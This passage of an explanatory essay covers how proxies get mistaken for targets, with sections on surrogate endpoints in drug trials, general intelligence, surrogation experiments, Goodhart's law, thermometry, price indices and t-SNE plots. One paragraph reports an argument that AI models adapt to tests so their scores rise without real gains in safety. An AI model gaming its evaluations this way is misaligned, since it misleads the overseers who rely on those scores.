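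Checking this criterion takes a trial that records both the marker and the true outcome, which is the long and expensive trial that the surrogate was meant to avoid. The criterion also requires a difference to be zero, and a small trial can miss a real difference. Comparing patients with the same marker level undoes some of the benefit of randomisation, because the two arms contain the same kinds of people overall, but those who share a marker level may differ between arms. In the table above, the patient with a marker of 2 is B on placebo but A on the drug.

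Prentice's own example shows that the criterion is hard to meet. Suppose researchers want to judge breast cancer screening by counting diagnoses of advanced cancer instead of deaths. The criterion places two requirements on the definition of "advanced", and meeting one makes the other harder to meet. First, screening must not change the risk of dying of breast cancer among women without such a diagnosis, so the definition has to be broad enough to include nearly every dangerous tumour. Second, screening must not change that risk among women with the diagnosis, so the definition has to be narrow enough to exclude tumours that screening still catches at a more treatable stage.

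A marker that works as a surrogate for one treatment may not work for another. Prentice thought that blood pressure might serve as a surrogate for heart disease in trials of blood pressure drugs, but probably not in trials of cholesterol drugs, which could prevent heart disease without changing blood pressure. He allowed that evidence for one treatment could support using the surrogate for closely related ones, but was "somewhat pessimistic" about surrogates in general. Molenberghs et al. (2002) add that the criterion matches Prentice's definition exactly only when marker and outcome are both yes-or-no variables.

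### What surrogates make possible

Without surrogates, some trials would be too large or too slow to run. Deaths and heart attacks are rare enough that investigators may need thousands of patients and several years to see a difference, whereas a marker changes in nearly everyone within weeks. Fierce Biotech's *Merck dives into detailed phase 3 data* describes a 301-patient trial of enlicitide, a new cholesterol pill. By day 56, LDL had fallen by 64.6 percent on enlicitide and by 36.5 percent on the best comparison treatment. The pelacarsen trial needed about 28 times as many patients and nearly five years.

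LDL is also a much better supported surrogate than premature beats were. Several kinds of LDL-lowering drugs have reduced heart attacks in large trials. These include injected antibodies against PCSK9, the protein that enlicitide also blocks. But this evidence doesn't cover every drug that lowers LDL. *Evidence-based goals in LDL-C reduction* reports that niacin lowers LDL but did not reduce cardiovascular disease or deaths when patients took it on top of a statin.

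People with advanced cancer can die before a useful drug reaches them if approval waits for survival data. Since 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has offered accelerated approval to drugs for serious conditions, based on surrogates "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. Companies must then run confirmatory trials. In cancer the usual surrogates are the share of patients whose tumours shrink and progression-free survival, which is the time until the disease worsens or the patient dies.

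*Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) examined 90 uses of cancer drugs that received accelerated approval between 2012 and 2020, and the 178,708 people on Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, who got them early. In its model, early access added 76,164 years of life, or about five months per patient. Three approvals, for melanoma and lung cancer, produced 68 percent of the gains, while 41 of the 90 uses produced none. The extra cost to Medicare ranged from about $26,000 per year of life gained in melanoma to $4.5 million in breast cancer.

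### How often the cancer surrogates were right

Trials have shown longer survival for 27 of those 90 uses and no survival benefit for 30, while the effect on survival is not yet known for the other 33. *Clinical benefit and regulatory outcomes of cancer drugs receiving accelerated approval* (2024) followed an earlier group of 46, approved between 2013 and 2017, for more than five years and also counted better quality of life as a benefit. Nineteen had shown neither longer survival nor better quality of life, and seven still had no results. That leaves 20 with a benefit, which matches the 43 percent reported in The ASCO Post's *Fewer than half of accelerated approval drugs demonstrated benefit within 5 years*.

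About half of the drug uses with known results helped patients (27 of 57 in one study and 20 of 39 in the other). The two studies cover many of the same drugs, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, and the missing results could raise or lower the figure. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* reports a lower rate. Of 102 confirmatory trials, 34 showed a significant change in survival, and 14 of the 35 that reported quality of life showed a significant result for it.

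A trial can miss a drug's survival benefit because it is too small, or because patients in the comparison group switch to the new drug when their cancer grows. Avastin's failure in advanced breast cancer was clearer. The FDA approved it because it delayed tumour growth, then revoked the approval after several randomised trials found no gain in survival and significant side effects, according to an article that the statistician Andrew Gelman quotes.

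Even regular approval doesn't necessarily show that a drug improves the clinical outcome, because the FDA often bases that approval on another surrogate. Naci and colleagues found that it did so for 26 of the 51 uses that moved from accelerated to regular approval. In the 2024 study, the figure was 29 of 48.

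## How a proxy comes to be treated as the target

Before CAST, the case for giving encainide and flecainide to people who had survived a heart attack ran roughly as follows:

1. Among these patients, those with fewer premature beats are less likely to die.
2. Encainide and flecainide reduce premature beats.
3. Therefore encainide and flecainide reduce deaths.

Steps 1 and 2 were true, but nobody had shown that step 1 also held for patients whose premature beats a drug had suppressed.

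Every substitution of a proxy for its target leaves out a premise. It starts from evidence that the proxy can be used to answer a question about the target within some range of conditions. Someone then cites the proxy without the range, as when "patients with fewer premature beats die less often" becomes "fewer premature beats mean fewer deaths". Finally, someone reads the proxy in a new case and draws a conclusion about the target. The evidence may be good and the reading accurate, but the conclusion follows only if the new case lies within the range. This premise is easy to overlook once the range is no longer mentioned. Logicians since Aristotle have recognised the general mistake of treating a claim that holds under certain conditions as if it held without any.

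Even if the conclusion happens to be true, the person has still substituted the proxy for the target, because they would have trusted a wrong reading just as much.

Some people go further and believe that the proxy is the target. If intelligence is just a test score, no pupil can fall outside the test's range, so the extra premise that a given pupil falls within it seems unnecessary.

### Abstractions mistaken for things

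In *Science and the Modern World* (1925), the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead called a version of this belief the fallacy of misplaced concreteness, the error of "mistaking the abstract for the concrete". His main example was the idea that a piece of matter has a position at an instant, and that one can describe this fully without mentioning any other place or time. Mathematicians arrive at an instant with no duration by imagining shorter and shorter periods. Such instants are extremely useful for calculating orbits, but Whitehead objected to treating them as what nature is made of. For example, a rising ball and a falling ball can be at the same height at the same instant. To tell them apart, a physicist needs their velocities, which depend on where they are just before and after.

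People can commit Whitehead's fallacy with a concept as well as with a score. William James had described a similar mistake, "vicious abstractionism", in 1909. Someone picks out one feature of a thing, classifies the thing by it, and then treats the thing as "nothing but" an example of that class. A teacher does this by going from "she scored 7" to "she is a 7". Details the mark doesn't show, such as the fact that all her mistakes were in geometry, then seem not to exist.

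### The dispute over general intelligence

The best-known charge of this kind concerns intelligence. In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman reported that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others. He explained this with a single general factor, *g*, which contributes to every test. In his model, a pupil's score on test i is

zᵢ = aᵢg + eᵢ

where aᵢ is how strongly the test depends on g, and eᵢ is everything specific to that test. If scores and g are on a standard scale and the specific parts are unrelated to g and to each other, the correlation between two tests is the product of their a's. Three tests with a's of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 would have correlations of 0.56, 0.48 and 0.42.

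A psychologist can also work backwards from the correlations. For the first test, a² = 0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42 = 0.64, so a = 0.8. Three positive correlations usually give an answer like this no matter what produced them, so a fit to three tests is little evidence for g. Four tests can show that the model is wrong, because it predicts that r₁₂r₃₄ = r₁₃r₂₄, where r₁₂ is the correlation between tests 1 and 2.

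Stephen Jay Gould, a palaeontologist, argued in *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981) that Spearman and his successors had treated this statistical factor as a real thing in people's heads, an error usually called reification. He pointed out that quantities can share a strong common factor for trivial reasons. His examples included his own age, the population of Mexico and the weight of his pet turtle, which had all risen over the same ten years. He also noted that the American psychologist Louis Thurstone had described the same kind of test data with several separate abilities and no general factor, and that the two descriptions fitted equally well. Gould reasoned that g can't be a real thing if it can disappear when a statistician chooses different axes.

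Arthur Jensen, a psychologist whom Gould criticised, replied that researchers treat g as a hypothetical quantity, much as physicists treat gravity, and that nobody thought it was an object in the brain. John Carroll, who had reanalysed more than 460 sets of test results, objected to Gould's statistics. Thurstone's separate abilities correlate with each other, so repeating the analysis on them produces a general factor again. Defenders also point out that intelligence test scores predict school grades with a correlation of about 0.5, which would be unlikely if the scores were meaningless.

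These replies show that g is a stable pattern in test scores and useful for prediction, but not that it has a single cause. In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that the pattern could arise without one. Suppose the mind has 100 small, unrelated abilities of equal weight, and each test draws on 60 of them at random. Two tests will share 36 abilities on average, so every pair of tests will correlate at about 36/60, or 0.6, just as if one factor lay behind them all. Yet across ten tests, fewer than one of the 100 abilities, on average, contributes to all ten.

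Gould's charge therefore applies to anyone who infers a single cause from the correlations alone, but not to a psychologist who uses test scores to predict grades and has checked that the scores predict them. It is still disputed which of these practices describes most intelligence research.

### Answering an easier question

Reification describes what people come to believe, but not why. In 2002 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick proposed a mechanism they called attribute substitution. When a target is hard to assess and a related attribute comes to mind more easily, people judge that attribute instead without noticing the switch, unless they consciously reject it as a substitute.

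One of their examples comes from a survey that asked students how happy they were with their lives and how many dates they had had in the past month. When the question about happiness came first, the answers were almost unrelated. When the question about dates came first, the correlation was 0.66, apparently because students with their love lives in mind used them to judge their lives as a whole. (Later research suggests that the order of questions usually matters much less than this.)

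A published score is well suited to attribute substitution because it is concrete, easy to recall, and already presented as a stand-in for the harder question. This mechanism would also explain why people who can state the difference between a proxy and its target still confuse them in practice, since they have to remember the difference when they judge.

### Experiments on surrogation

Accounting researchers have tested this idea on managers. A company might want to please its customers and measure its progress with a survey. Pleasing customers is a construct, a quality that no one can observe directly, and the survey score is a proxy for it. In *Lost in Translation*, Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012) coined the term *surrogation* for acting as though the measure were the construct.

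Researchers ran two experiments on how pay affects surrogation, the tendency to treat a measure as if it were the strategy it represents. People surrogated most when their pay depended on a single measure of the strategy, and less when it depended on several. The tendency persisted after the researchers removed the incentive, and even when following the measure meant giving up a better payoff, so greed alone can't explain it. Using several measures may help because their results can conflict, which reminds people that no single measure is the strategy itself.

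In *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems*, Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2013) then tested whether managers surrogate less if they help to set the strategy. Choosing the strategy reduced surrogation, but deliberating about it without choosing did not. They concluded that making the choice appears both necessary and sufficient to mitigate the problem. "Necessary" is too strong, because their earlier experiments had reduced surrogation by using several measures.

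Akinyele (2019), in *The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation*, asked 80 online workers to read a short business case and make decisions as if they were managers. He randomly varied whether participants received fixed pay or pay for performance, and whether the company's culture emphasised control or flexibility. Those on performance pay surrogated significantly more, in line with the earlier results. Culture made no significant difference, but this is weak evidence that it doesn't matter, because with 40 people on each side of a comparison, a difference must be about 0.6 standard deviations for an experiment to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. Experienced managers may also behave differently from online workers who have just read about a company.

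Tying pay to a measure makes surrogation worse, but surrogation also happens without it. *Surrogation*, a study of the roles of measurement and mental effort, found that the presence of a measure was enough to lead managers to surrogate, even when it didn't affect their pay. It also found support for the theory that surrogating takes less mental effort than keeping the measure and the strategy separate. Both findings fit attribute substitution, which requires an available number but not a reward.

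*An fMRI Investigation of the Neurocognitive Processing of Measures and Strategic Objectives* looked for signs of this effort by comparing people's brain activity as they processed phrases about measures and phrases about strategies. Regions that respond more to concrete words were more active for measures, and regions that respond more to abstract words were more active for strategies. Greater brain activity and longer response times were associated with less surrogation.

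The researchers took this as evidence that thinking harder can reduce the error. But activity and response times were only correlated with less surrogation, and careful people might take longer and surrogate less for some other reason. A region that responds to concrete words may also respond to many other things, so its activity is only indirect evidence of how someone thinks about a measure. The scans add a plausible explanation of why measures are easier to think about, but an experiment that made only some participants think harder would provide stronger evidence about how to prevent surrogation.

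A more flexible system of measures may also reduce surrogation. In *Reducing Strategy Surrogation* (2023), Mandy Cheng, Linda Chang and Kelly Wang tested this with decisions about product innovation. Flexibility helped when the business environment was changing quickly and investing in one thing meant giving up another.

### Belief and pretence in a chess experiment

Someone who follows a measure at work may be trying to please the boss, or may have mistaken the measure for the target. Bentley (2019), in *Decreasing Operational Distortion and Surrogation Through Narrative Reporting*, designed an experiment that separates the two. His participants were experienced chess players, and the proxy was the material count, which compares the pieces each side has left but not their positions. A chess engine's score includes both and better predicts who will win.

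Strategic Finance's *let me explain!* describes an experiment in which participants acting as employees studied ten chess positions and their material counts in each of three phases, and bet on whether white or black would win. They bet for themselves in the first and third phases and for a boss in the second. In the second phase, the boss evaluated four employees at a time and divided a bonus among them. Every employee wrote a few sentences explaining each bet. In one group the boss saw the bets, the material counts and these explanations, and in the other the boss saw only the bets and material counts.

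Some positions favoured one side because it had extra pieces (a material advantage), and others because of where the pieces stood (a strategic advantage). In one pair, the engine scores were 4.34 and 4.36, but the material counts were 4 and 0. An expert should bet about the same on both. Bentley measured bias as the average bet on positions with a material advantage minus the average bet on positions with a strategic one.

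This bias rose in the second phase among employees whose boss couldn't read their explanations. Betting this way may have been a sensible way to win a bonus from a boss who saw only the material count. But the bias persisted in the third phase, when there was no boss to impress and biased bets could only cost them money. In both later phases, employees whose boss read their explanations bet much as they had before.

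Strategic Finance concludes that the first group had come to believe in the measure, though habit could also explain why people kept betting the same way for ten more games. But Bentley also found that explanations helped more among people with a strong preference for consistency, which fits his theory that people adjust their beliefs to justify what they have been doing. Either way, experienced players had begun to neglect something they had considered at most an hour or so earlier, even though it was still visible on the boards in front of them.

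### Goodhart's law

Bentley's second phase is an example of Goodhart's law, which people often confuse with substitution. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once a government relies on them for control. The usual version, which Stumborg, Blasius and colleagues (2022), in *Goodhart's Law*, quote, is that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". ("Target" here means a goal that people try to hit.)

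British officials in India reportedly paid a bounty for cobra skins. People bred cobras to collect it, then released them when the officials found out. The story is poorly documented, but the historian Michael Vann has found good evidence of a similar scheme in French colonial Hanoi. In 1902 the authorities there paid for rats' tails, and people cut off the tails and let the rats go to breed.

Goodhart's law describes how people's behaviour changes the relationship between a proxy and its target, while substitution concerns how someone reasons from one to the other. The rat catchers of Hanoi gamed the measure without confusing it with the target, since they knew how many rats they had let go. Someone who misjudges the size of Greenland from a Mercator map commits substitution, although nobody has gamed the map. People also confused a measure with a strategy in the experiments where no pay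 was attached to the measure.

Writers on surrogation do not always distinguish mistaking a measure for its target from knowingly gaming it. Akinyele says that lecturers who raise grades at the end of term to get better ratings from students have confused the ratings with good teaching. But the lecturers may know that generous marks don't improve their lectures. In an article that the NZ Herald republished, Michael Harris and Bill Tayler explain the Wells Fargo scandal partly by surrogation. The bank wanted long-term relationships with its customers and tracked them by counting how many products it sold to each. Staff opened 3.5 million accounts without customers' consent. Harris and Tayler acknowledge that pay, sales quotas and a permissive culture also contributed. These could have led staff to open the fake accounts even if no employee mistook an account for a relationship. The managers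 who accepted the sales figures as a sign of good relationships more plausibly mistook the proxy for the target.

Each error can lead to the other. Strategic Finance uses the example of an IT help desk that judges technicians by the number of requests they close. If an easy request takes ten minutes and a hard one takes an hour, a technician who alternates between them closes about 14 in an eight-hour shift, while one who takes only easy requests closes 48. A manager who confuses the number of closed requests with good service will reward the second technician, and others will do the same as that technician. As in the chess experiment, the technicians may then come to believe that the number is what matters.

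The term *proxy failure* covers a wider class of cases, in which pressure to increase a proxy pulls it away from the goal it was meant to serve. The researchers who proposed the term apply it to brains and to animals competing for mates as well as to companies, so it doesn't require anyone to hold a false belief. Higgins, Gillett and colleagues (2024) argue in *Proxy failure and poor measurement practices in psychological science* that making a proxy more legible can make it less faithful to its target. For example, a single number for depression is easier to compare than an interview but leaves out more. Legibility also makes attribute substitution easier, because people can readily use a clear number in place of a harder judgement.

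*Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, applies Goodhart's law to AI oversight. It argues that models can adapt to tests without any human directing them to, so scores can improve without the models becoming safer or more useful. This would change what a score indicates even if everyone understood the problem. A regulator who still treated the score as proof of safety would also be substituting the proxy for the target.

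### Temperature before thermometers

In the cases so far, everyone agrees that the target differs from the proxy. Temperature is a harder case, because people learned much of what they know about it from thermometers. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher and historian Hasok Chang explains that early scientists had to know the true temperature to check that mercury expands evenly as it gets hotter, but they could learn it only from a thermometer.

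Thermometers filled with different liquids gave different readings at the same temperature. Suppose we mark the liquid levels in a mercury thermometer and a water thermometer at the freezing and boiling points of water, and divide the distance between the marks into 100 equal parts. At what we now call 50 °C, the mercury thermometer reads close to 50, but the water thermometer reads about 28 (leaving aside the expansion of the glass). Water also shrinks as it warms from 0 to 4 °C and then expands, so the water thermometer gives the same reading at 0 °C and at about 8 °C, however carefully we read it.

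In the eighteenth century the Genevan scientist Jean-André De Luc tried to choose the best liquid for thermometers by mixing hot and cold water. Equal amounts of water at the freezing and boiling points should give a mixture halfway between, and mercury thermometers came closest to showing that temperature. But his test assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for every degree, which nobody could check without a trustworthy thermometer. In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault used a test that assumed less, checking whether thermometers of the same type agreed with each other. At high temperatures, mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass disagreed by several degrees, so they could not all be right. Air thermometers filled to different densities agreed closely, so he preferred air.

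The agreement among air thermometers ruled out the idea that temperature was whatever any mercury thermometer showed, but it didn't prove that air thermometers were correct, since they could all have been wrong in the same way. Chang describes how scientists start with an imperfect standard, use it to build a better one, and then use the better one to correct the first. They first relied on their sense of hot and cold, then used thermometers to show that this sense is unreliable. Lukewarm water, for example, feels cold to a hand that has been in hot water and warm to one that has been in cold. Lord Kelvin later defined temperature through the theory of heat, so that the definition no longer depended on any particular substance.

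A scientist in 1750 could reasonably use a mercury thermometer as a provisional standard, but making it the permanent standard would have been a mistake, because disagreements with other thermometers could then never have counted as evidence against it.

### Bridgman's operations

The American physicist Percy Bridgman wrote in *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927) that a "concept is synonymous with the corresponding set of operations". Length, for example, is what one gets by laying a measuring rod end to end. On this view, which became known as operationalism, nobody could mistake a measure for its target, because the two would be the same thing. Bridgman was responding to Einstein, who had shown that physicists were wrong to assume that "at the same time" had a clear meaning for distant events without saying how to check it.

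If a concept is just the operations used to measure it, as Bridgman held, a proxy can't differ from its target, because the target is whatever the operations measure. But mercury and air thermometers would then measure two different concepts, so Regnault could not have asked which was the better measure of temperature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* notes that philosophers still have little consensus on how to define measurement, but most contemporary authors hold that it aims to represent aspects of some concrete system. On that account, the result of a correctly performed operation can still be wrong, which Bridgman's view rules out.

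Operational definitions also fail to prevent substitution outside physics. In 1923 the psychologist Edwin Boring proposed, as a starting point, to define intelligence as the capacity to do well in an intelligence test. He was free to define the word that way, but a school that rejects a child for low "intelligence" usually means something broader, such as the ability to learn. If the school uses Boring's definition to measure the child and the everyday meaning to make its decision, the shared word makes the difference easy to miss. Psychologists use the term "jingle fallacy" for assuming that two things are the same because they share a name.

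The everyday meaning of a word can also shift towards what is measured. *Measuring social consensus* (2024) quotes a warning that once a quality has a scale, people usually change their concept of the quality to match. This change improved the concept of temperature, because thermometers allowed finer and more consistent distinctions than the human hand. But if people came to think of friendship as the number of contacts on a phone, they would lose distinctions they once used the word to make.

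Bridgman's view does contain a useful warning. Astronomers can't lay a rod between two stars, so they measure the distance with light and geometry. He thought this was, strictly, a different concept from length measured with a rod and deserved a different name. Even without going that far, we can accept his point that two methods that agree where both have been tried may not measure the same thing where only one of them works. Using a single word for both makes it easy to overlook the assumption that they do.

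### Price indices

A price index partly defines what it measures. Inflation is a rise in the general level of prices, but someone has to decide how much each of the millions of prices counts toward that level.

Suppose a household buys 10 kg of beef and 10 kg of chicken a month, at $5 per kg each. Beef then doubles in price, and the household switches to 4 kg of beef and 14 kg of chicken. The old basket used to cost $100 and now costs $150, a rise of 50 percent. The new basket costs $110 and would have cost $90 before, a rise of 22 percent. Some statisticians take the geometric mean of the two price ratios, which gives a rise of 35 percent. All three calculations are correct, and checking the prices more carefully would not show which is the true rate of inflation.

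The inflation rate that a statistics office publishes can be wrong. If only beef rose in price, an index that left out beef would show no inflation, although a household that buys beef would be worse off. Economists often use a price index to estimate how much more money people need to live as well as before, which gives them a target to check the index against. In 1996 a commission of economists under Michael Boskin estimated that the US consumer price index overstated the annual rise in the cost of living by about 1.1 percentage points.

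The same index can be both a target and a proxy. US Social Security adjusts pensions according to a price index for households of urban wage earners and clerical workers. For an official working out next year's payment, the index is the target, because the law requires its use. For a politician who wants to know whether pensioners can still afford their usual standard of living, the index is a proxy. Pensioners spend their money differently from wage earners, with more of it going on medical care, so the politician needs evidence that the index works for pensioners too.

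### When treating the proxy as the target is no error

The Social Security official makes no error because the question is about the index itself. The same is true of a teacher deciding which pupils reached a published pass mark. A researcher can also define a word by a measure, as Boring did, without substituting a proxy for the target, as long as every conclusion uses the word in that sense.

In most everyday cases, though, the proxy differs from the target, and people ignore the difference because it is too small to matter. Someone who looks at a thermometer and says that the room is at 20 °C doesn't need to add that mercury expands slightly unevenly. Within a proxy's range, speaking of the two as one saves time and does no harm. How people respond to evidence shows whether they have confused the two. A chess player who counts pieces to estimate quickly who is ahead will change their mind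 on seeing that the king is trapped, but a player who has confused having more pieces with winning will stick to the count or fail to look at the king's position at all.

Jeff Reinking, Vicky Arnold and Steve Sutton studied 27 executives and middle managers and found that executives deliberately design dashboards so that staff will treat the measures as the strategy. Managers who thought their measures matched the strategy also tended to report better performance, though both the match and the performance were the managers' own perceptions. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Don’t Let Metrics Critics Undermine Your Business* defends metrics more broadly, arguing that the best strategies increasingly have the best metrics. It quotes the historian Jerry Muller, a prominent critic of metrics, as saying that the problem is "not measurement" but "excessive measurement and inappropriate measurement".

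This arrangement makes sense for a help desk. A technician with a queue of callers can't consider what good service is before each call, and may do better with a simple figure to aim for. But the arrangement is safe only if someone else checks whether the figure still reflects good service, for example by calling the customers whose requests took longest. Executives who read only the dashboard will see that 48 requests are closed each day, but not that other customers are still waiting.

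## Two-dimensional plots read as the shape of the data

Biologists can measure the activity of thousands of genes in a single cell. Each cell then has thousands of coordinates, one for each gene, which is too many to picture. Researchers therefore usually compute an embedding, which gives every cell a position in two dimensions, and plot the cells as dots. The dots often form clusters. Anscombe recommended graphs as a check on numerical summaries, but this kind of graph is itself a summary, so readers can be wrong to take a wide gap between clusters as a big difference or a large cluster as a varied group.

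Most of the argument is about t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding), which Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton published in 2008, and UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection), which followed in 2018. Both aim to keep each point close to its nearest neighbours. Principal component analysis (PCA), a much older method, finds the two perpendicular directions in which the data vary most and drops all the others. Points that differ only in the dropped directions land on top of each other, but PCA never draws two points further apart than they are in the original data.

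### How t-SNE places the dots

t-SNE begins by calculating how strongly each point is tied to every other point. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, set out the steps. If d(i,j) is the distance between points i and j in the original data, the affinity of i for j is

p(j|i) = exp(−d(i,j)²/2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−d(i,k)²/2σᵢ²)

where the sum runs over every point k other than i. The affinities of each point add up to 1, and its nearest neighbours get most of that total. The number σᵢ controls how quickly affinity falls with distance.

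Users set σᵢ indirectly by choosing a perplexity, which is roughly the number of neighbours each point should have. Formally, perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the entropy (in bits) of a point's affinities, where entropy measures how evenly they are spread. A point that divides its affinity equally among 30 others has a perplexity of 30. The program adjusts σᵢ for each point until the point's perplexity matches the chosen value, so σᵢ is small in crowded regions and large in sparse ones. The size of an island in the plot is therefore a poor guide to how spread out the group is in the data. If one isolated group of cells is ten times as spread out as another but otherwise identical, the affinities within the two groups are the same, and t-SNE will tend to draw them at about the same size.

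The program then averages the two affinities for each pair, so that P(i,j) = (p(j|i) + p(i|j))/2n for n points. It also calculates affinities for the dots on the page, using a different formula:

Q(i,j) = (1 + D(i,j)²)⁻¹ / Σ (1 + D(k,l)²)⁻¹

Here D is the distance on the page, and the sum covers all pairs. This affinity falls slowly with distance. At D = 3, the numerator is still a tenth of its value at zero, whereas exp(−D²) would have fallen to about a ten-thousandth. This slow fall, called a heavy tail, helps because a plane has far less room around each point than a space with many dimensions. It lets t-SNE place moderately similar points well apart instead of crowding them together in the middle.

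Finally, the program moves the dots in small steps to reduce the mismatch between the two sets of affinities, the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

Σ P(i,j) log(P(i,j)/Q(i,j))

The divergence is zero only if P and Q are equal for every pair. Each term is weighted by P(i,j), so drawing close neighbours far apart increases the divergence more than drawing distant points side by side. The program stops when small moves no longer reduce the divergence, and a different starting arrangement can lead to a different plot.

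UMAP is broadly similar. *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* (Jeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes how it links each point to its nearest neighbours, weights the links, and arranges the dots so that links on the page match those in the data as closely as possible. UMAP measures the mismatch by cross-entropy, which is related to the divergence above.

### Adding a constant to every squared distance

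Suppose a cell is compared with only two others, at squared distances of 1 and 9, and that 2σ² is 4. The two exponentials are exp(−1/4) and exp(−9/4), so the nearer cell gets 88 percent of the affinity and the farther one 12 percent. Adding 100 to both squared distances multiplies each exponential by exp(−25). This factor cancels because it is in both the numerator and the denominator, so the shares stay at 88 and 12 percent. The perplexity is also unchanged, so the program sets σ to the same value.

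The distances, however, have changed from 1 and 3 to √101 and √109, or about 10.05 and 10.44. The farther cell used to be three times as far away as the nearer one and is now only 1.04 times as far. Adding 100 to the squared distance between every pair of cells in a dataset leaves the t-SNE plot the same.

The plot can also make the difference look much larger than it is. If the nearer dot is at a distance of 1, t-SNE would have to put the farther dot at about 3.7 to match shares of 88 and 12 percent (leaving aside the averaging over pairs). One cell would then look almost four times as far away as the other, when their real distances differ by 4 percent.

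Such data can always be constructed by moving each point √50 units along a new axis of its own. Any two points then differ by √50 on each of two new axes, which adds 50 + 50 = 100 to their squared distance. If the added constant is large enough, all the points are almost equally far from each other.

Bergam and colleagues use this to prove that the plot cannot show how distinct the clusters in the data are. They measure distinctness with the silhouette score. For each point, let a be its average distance to the rest of its own cluster and b its average distance to the nearest other cluster. The score is (b − a) divided by the larger of the two, averaged over all points. It is near 1 for tight, well-separated clusters and near 0 when the clusters are barely distinct. In the example, if a is 1 and b is 3, the score falls from 0.67 to 0.04 after adding 100. They prove that for any clustered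 dataset and any fraction between 0 and 1, there is an "impostor" dataset whose silhouette score is that fraction of the original and whose possible t-SNE plots are exactly the same at every perplexity.

They built an impostor dataset from a well-known set of 2,638 blood cells with 50 coordinates each. They shrank all the squared distances between cells until the largest was tiny, added 1 to each, and found points with those distances. The t-SNE plots of the real and impostor data are hard to tell apart, even though the clusters in the impostor data are far less distinct. The ranking of distances is the same in both datasets, so each cell keeps the same nearest neighbours, but the plot does not show how much nearer they are than the other cells.

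Earlier mathematicians had proved that t-SNE shows clusters when the data contain sufficiently well-separated ones. The converse is false, as the impostors show, so a reader who sees clusters in a plot cannot conclude that the data contain distinct clusters. Nearly identical datasets can also give very different plots. Bergam and colleagues produced a range of them from 200 points that were all the same distance apart by changing the squared distances by about 1 percent or less.

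Ignoring a constant can also help. Suppose a machine adds random error with a variance of 1 to each of 2,000 gene measurements. The errors add about 4,000 to every squared distance, give or take 3 percent, and could hide real clusters from any method that uses raw distances. t-SNE can recover some of the hidden pattern because it ignores the part that all pairs share, a benefit Bergam and colleagues acknowledge. But an impostor and a noisy dataset can have the same distances, so the plot can't show whether t-SNE has removed measurement error or exaggerated the clusters by ignoring real differences between individual cells.

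Many researchers reduce their data with PCA before running t-SNE. Adding a constant then changes the plot, but Bergam and colleagues still found datasets with similar plots and very different cluster strengths. UMAP plots of the real and impostor blood cells also looked much the same, although the islands were in different positions.

### One extra point, and outliers that vanish

In another experiment, Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two clusters in 2,000 dimensions. t-SNE showed two clearly separate groups. When they added a single point at the average of all the others, the separation disappeared. PCA showed two clusters with and without the added point.

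This happens because in high dimensions the middle of the data is closer to every point than the points are to each other. If each coordinate has a variance of 1, two points in the same cluster are about 63 units apart, but each is about 45 units from the cluster's centre. The two clusters were close enough that the added point, midway between them, became the nearest neighbour of most of the data. t-SNE therefore gave the new point affinity that it had previously given to pairs within each cluster. At a perplexity of 1, all of that affinity can shift to the new point, and t-SNE then can't distinguish data with a silhouette score of 0.42 from data with no clusters.

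Real data was harder to disrupt. The researchers used 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics, which a language model had turned into points in 1,024 dimensions. Adding 220 points halved the silhouette score of the t-SNE plot. The researchers designed these points to confuse the topics, by averaging articles with the centres of misleading clusters. This is good evidence that islands can be fragile, but it doesn't show how often ordinary datasets contain points that destroy them. UMAP was less sensitive to a single added point, though several could still change the shape of its clusters a lot.

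t-SNE does the opposite to outliers, pulling them toward the other points. A cell's affinities to the other cells add up to 1 even if it is extremely far from all of them, so the program must put it near some of them. Bergam and colleagues measure how extreme an outlier is by the gap between it and the other points, divided by the width of the rest of the data. They prove that in a t-SNE plot of many points this ratio can't exceed about 3.27, however large it was in the data. In their experiments it seldom exceeded 0.2.

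A two-dimensional plot can hide the rare cases someone is looking for. One study plotted a sample of 5,050 financial transactions, including 50 frauds, from a set of 284,807 that contained 492 frauds. The 50 frauds stood apart from the rest in the original data. t-SNE mixed them in with the ordinary transactions, while PCA kept most of them separate.

Jeon and colleagues, by contrast, class t-SNE and UMAP as suitable for finding outliers. They rely on a user study in which people found outliers better with t-SNE and UMAP plots than with PCA plots. Both results can be right, because a plot may show that a point belongs to no cluster without showing how far away it is in the original data, and the outliers in the user study may not resemble fraud. But the transactions show that a t-SNE plot can show no outliers even when the data contain some.

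### Limits on every flat plot

Some losses are unavoidable no matter how the plot is drawn. Take a cell with six neighbours, no two of which are neighbours of each other. A plot shows this correctly if, for some distance r, neighbours are less than r apart and all other pairs are at least r apart. The six neighbours must then lie less than r from the central dot, and at least two of them must be separated by an angle of 60 degrees or less around it. Those two are therefore less than r apart, so the plot wrongly shows them as neighbours. A plane has room for only five such neighbours, but a space with more dimensions has room for more.

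Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025), in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, extend this argument to whole datasets. They treat the data as a list of which points are neighbours, and relax the requirement so that pairs that are not neighbours need only be αr apart. When α is below 1, the two kinds of pair can overlap. For almost all possible lists of neighbours among n points, the number of dimensions needed is at least

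(log n − 2 log 2) / (2 log(8/α))

This holds even in curved spaces, with a suitable definition of dimension. In ordinary flat space with α = 1, almost all lists need at least n/15 − 1/4 dimensions, which is more than 660 for 10,000 points.

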